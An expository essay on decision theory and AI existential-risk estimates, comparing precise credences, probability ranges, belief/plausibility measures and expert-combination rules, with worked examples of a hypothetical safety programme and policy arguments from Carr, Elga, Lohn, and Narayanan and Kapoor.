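The endpoints of a range can be as arbitrary as any single number. Carr illustrates this with a case from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), in which a stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. "Between 20% and 80%" sounds like a more reasonable probability that the next object will be toothpaste than "54%", but the evidence gives no reason to stop at 80% rather than 80.001%.

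With AI, the ends of the range are much less certain. The 0.1% and 25% are only group medians, and including the estimates of Carlsmith's public reviewers would make the range much wider in both directions. Smithson and Segale found that ranges also shift with the wording of the question. A person's framework may also determine which probabilities seem possible to them.

Someone could avoid giving the range sharp ends by giving some probabilities in it more weight than others. Carr argues that these weights would just be credences about what the evidence supports, and that someone who has them no longer needs the range. Suppose an outsider is 75% confident that the evidence supports 0.1% and 25% confident that it supports 25%. One natural way to combine these is to take the weighted average, which is about 6.3%. She can act on 6.3% while being very unsure that it is the right credence to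 have.

On this view, a person with a precise credence isn't claiming too much. She can be 50% confident that the factory's coin will land heads and also think the coin is probably unfair. She can even doubt that 50% is the credence her evidence supports. If Joyce asks whether she knows enough to prefer the bet on fewer than 17 heads to the bet on the die, she can say no.

A defender of ranges might reply that the evidence sometimes doesn't support any exact figure, so there is no correct figure to be uncertain about. Carr answers that it may be indeterminate which precise credence is right without anyone being required to have an indeterminate one. Suppose someone promises a friend £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and the friend arrives in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether the promise requires payment, but that doesn't create a duty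 to pay in some indeterminate way.

This undermines the claim that thin evidence *requires* a range. It is less helpful to someone who needs a number, because Carr deliberately doesn't say which one to adopt. In the example, the 6.3% came entirely from the 75% and 25%, and the person who needs the number may be as unsure of those figures as she was of the risk.

### Acting on a range

Suppose a government counts an existential catastrophe as a loss of £200 trillion. A proposed safety programme costs £100 billion and would prevent one in every hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the programme's expected benefit is

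p × 1% × £200 trillion = p × £2,000 billion,

so it is worth its price if p is above 5%. At 25% the benefit is £500 billion, and at 0.1% it is only £2 billion.

The range is enough to settle the government's decision at some prices. It should buy the programme at £1 billion and refuse it at £600 billion, whichever probability in the range is right. Between £2 billion and £500 billion, some probabilities in the range favour buying and others favour refusing, so the decision depends on the rule the government uses for such cases.

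| Rule | Calculation at a price of £100 billion | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any option that some function favours | Gains £400 billion at 25%, loses £98 billion at 0.1% | Either |
| Choose the option with the better worst-case total | Expected loss of £49.6 trillion with the programme, £50 trillion without | Buy |
| Act only if the worst-case change is a gain | Loses £98 billion at 0.1% | Refuse |
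| Minimise the largest possible regret | £98 billion if it buys, £400 billion if it refuses | Buy |

The permissive rule in the first row is closest to the idea behind imprecise credence, but it gives officials no guidance. Cutting the price to £90 billion would still leave them without guidance, although it would settle the choice if the options were exactly tied.

The second and third rows show that "judge by the worst function" can mean opposite things. The worst function is the one at 25% if officials compare the total losses they might face, but the one at 0.1% if they compare how the programme changes those losses. Either way, they base the decision on a single function and ignore the rest of the range. If somebody persuaded them that 99% was also compatible with the evidence, the rule in the second row would have them pay up to £1,980 billion.

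The regret rule compares the worst mistake the government could make by buying with the worst it could make by refusing. For a yes-or-no choice like this one, it always gives the same answer as the midpoint of the range, so a government that reports a range to avoid splitting the difference still splits it if it then minimises regret. The midpoint here is 12.55%, which makes the programme worth £251 billion.

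Elga argues that this is a general problem. If people must bet as if the midpoint were their credence, the rule determines their behaviour exactly, which removes the reason for having a range. Permissive rules have a different fault. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain is 10% to 80%, and she knows that she is about to be offered two bets in turn. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. But Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at 10% and −$5 at 80%, so a permissive rule lets her refuse it. It also lets her refuse Bet B for the same kind of reason, so she can miss out on the guaranteed $5.

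Elga originally concluded that rational credences must be precise because no good decision rule exists for ranges. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others replied that some rules do forbid refusing both bets. Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who judges her options by the worst probability function in her range can avoid refusing both bets if she looks ahead. She can see that if she takes Bet A she will also want Bet B, because together they guarantee $5, which is better than nothing. A government that considers related AI measures one at a time, without looking ahead, could still reject a package that would be better than doing nothing, whatever the risk turned out to be.

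Worst-case rules can also make free information look harmful. Before Mark sees which label came up on the painted coin, a bet that wins £120 on heads and loses £100 on tails is worth £10 to him. After he sees it, his credence in heads spreads to the range 0% to 100%. The bet's worst-case value is then −£100, so he refuses it. If he foresees this, he should be willing to pay up to £10 to avoid seeing the label.

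### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Another approach is to report how much evidence there is on each side. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this for AI because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. In this approach, the "belief" in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and the claim's "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

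A six-sided die has one face with a star, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. At least one face in six has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three known faces has a star.

That answer assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones. If each hidden face instead has a 50% chance of having a star, the probability is 1/6 + (1/2 × 3/6) = 5/12, or 42%. Lohn notes that, from a Bayesian point of view, converting these measures into a single probability effectively turns ignorance into a uniform prior of 50%. Belief and plausibility therefore avoid the principle of indifference only if no one converts them.

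Separating the measures can show what people actually disagree about. In Lohn's scheme, the probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. A sceptic with 0.05% for, 49.95% against and 50% ignorance gets a probability of 0.1%. A worried person with 0.05% for, 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance gets 25%. They give the same weight to the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't suggest that the real groups differed in this way, and their stated reasons suggest that they didn't, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled it.

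Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and an analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it. Multiplying the figures gives 15% × 20% = 3% agreement on catastrophe and 85% × 80% = 68% agreement on no catastrophe. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 3/71, or 4.2%, for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

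The analyst could also treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance. Or she could trust each expert only 30%, multiplying each expert's figures for and against by 0.3 and treating the rest as ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
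| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert deserves 30% trust | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert deserves 30% trust | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

Multiplying the two experts' odds also gives Dempster's 4.2%, but this assumes they shared a prior of 50%. If both had started from a prior of 1%, the same estimates would combine to 81%. So a calculation can rely on a 50% prior even when nobody has asked for a single probability.

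Lohn admits that the choice of rules, with its "strange and varied outcomes", is an important shortcoming. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, but each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, leaving the tumour with a belief of 100%.

Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. Officials should keep asking experts for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. An expert who says "25%, with very little evidence either way" tells them much more than one who says only "25%". Lohn accepts that the answers will still be guesses, and people have had less practice at judging the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities.

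### Making policy without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave probabilities of AI catastrophe out of policy, because they think that past frequencies, theory and judgement all fail to support one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that past frequencies drawn from the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers use theory to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, by comparing computers with the human brain, but this depends on shaky assumptions and doesn't address whether people will lose control of the AI.

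The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which forecasters normally support with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. The forecaster who stops at 1% could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

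Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events expects about three of them to happen. If each event's true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and the forecaster's error will start to show. So researchers could test people on rare events by asking only about rare events. They would still have to show that skill at forecasting events such as dam failures carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown anything like that.

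Their argument is partly about legitimacy. They hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI development must justify their estimates. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This resembles the rule in the third row of the programme table, with the bottom of the range close to zero. The standard is reasonable for bans but demanding for safety research, which restricts nobody and may have few benefits if the risk is negligible.

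One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Few policies could pass both tests, so officials would often have to decide which end of the range matters more.

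A more general reply is that a decision made without a probability still implies one. A government that refuses the £100 billion programme acts as if the risk were below 5%. If it then pays £20 billion for another programme that would be equally effective on its own, it acts as if the risk were above 1%.

An implied figure may not be what anyone in the government believes. Officials might have refused the programme because voters opposed it, or because they couldn't decide and the deadline passed. Joyce argues more generally that one can't tell whether someone's behaviour reveals what she wants without knowing more about her state of mind (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

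Implied figures are still useful for checking whether decisions are consistent. Suppose one department refuses a £20 billion programme because it considers the risk too small, while another pays £100 billion for an equally effective one. If either programme would remove one hundredth of the risk, and both departments value the loss from a catastrophe at £200 trillion and care only about preventing it, the first is acting as if the risk were below 1% and the second as if it were above 5%. Saying that nobody can know the probability doesn't justify doing both.
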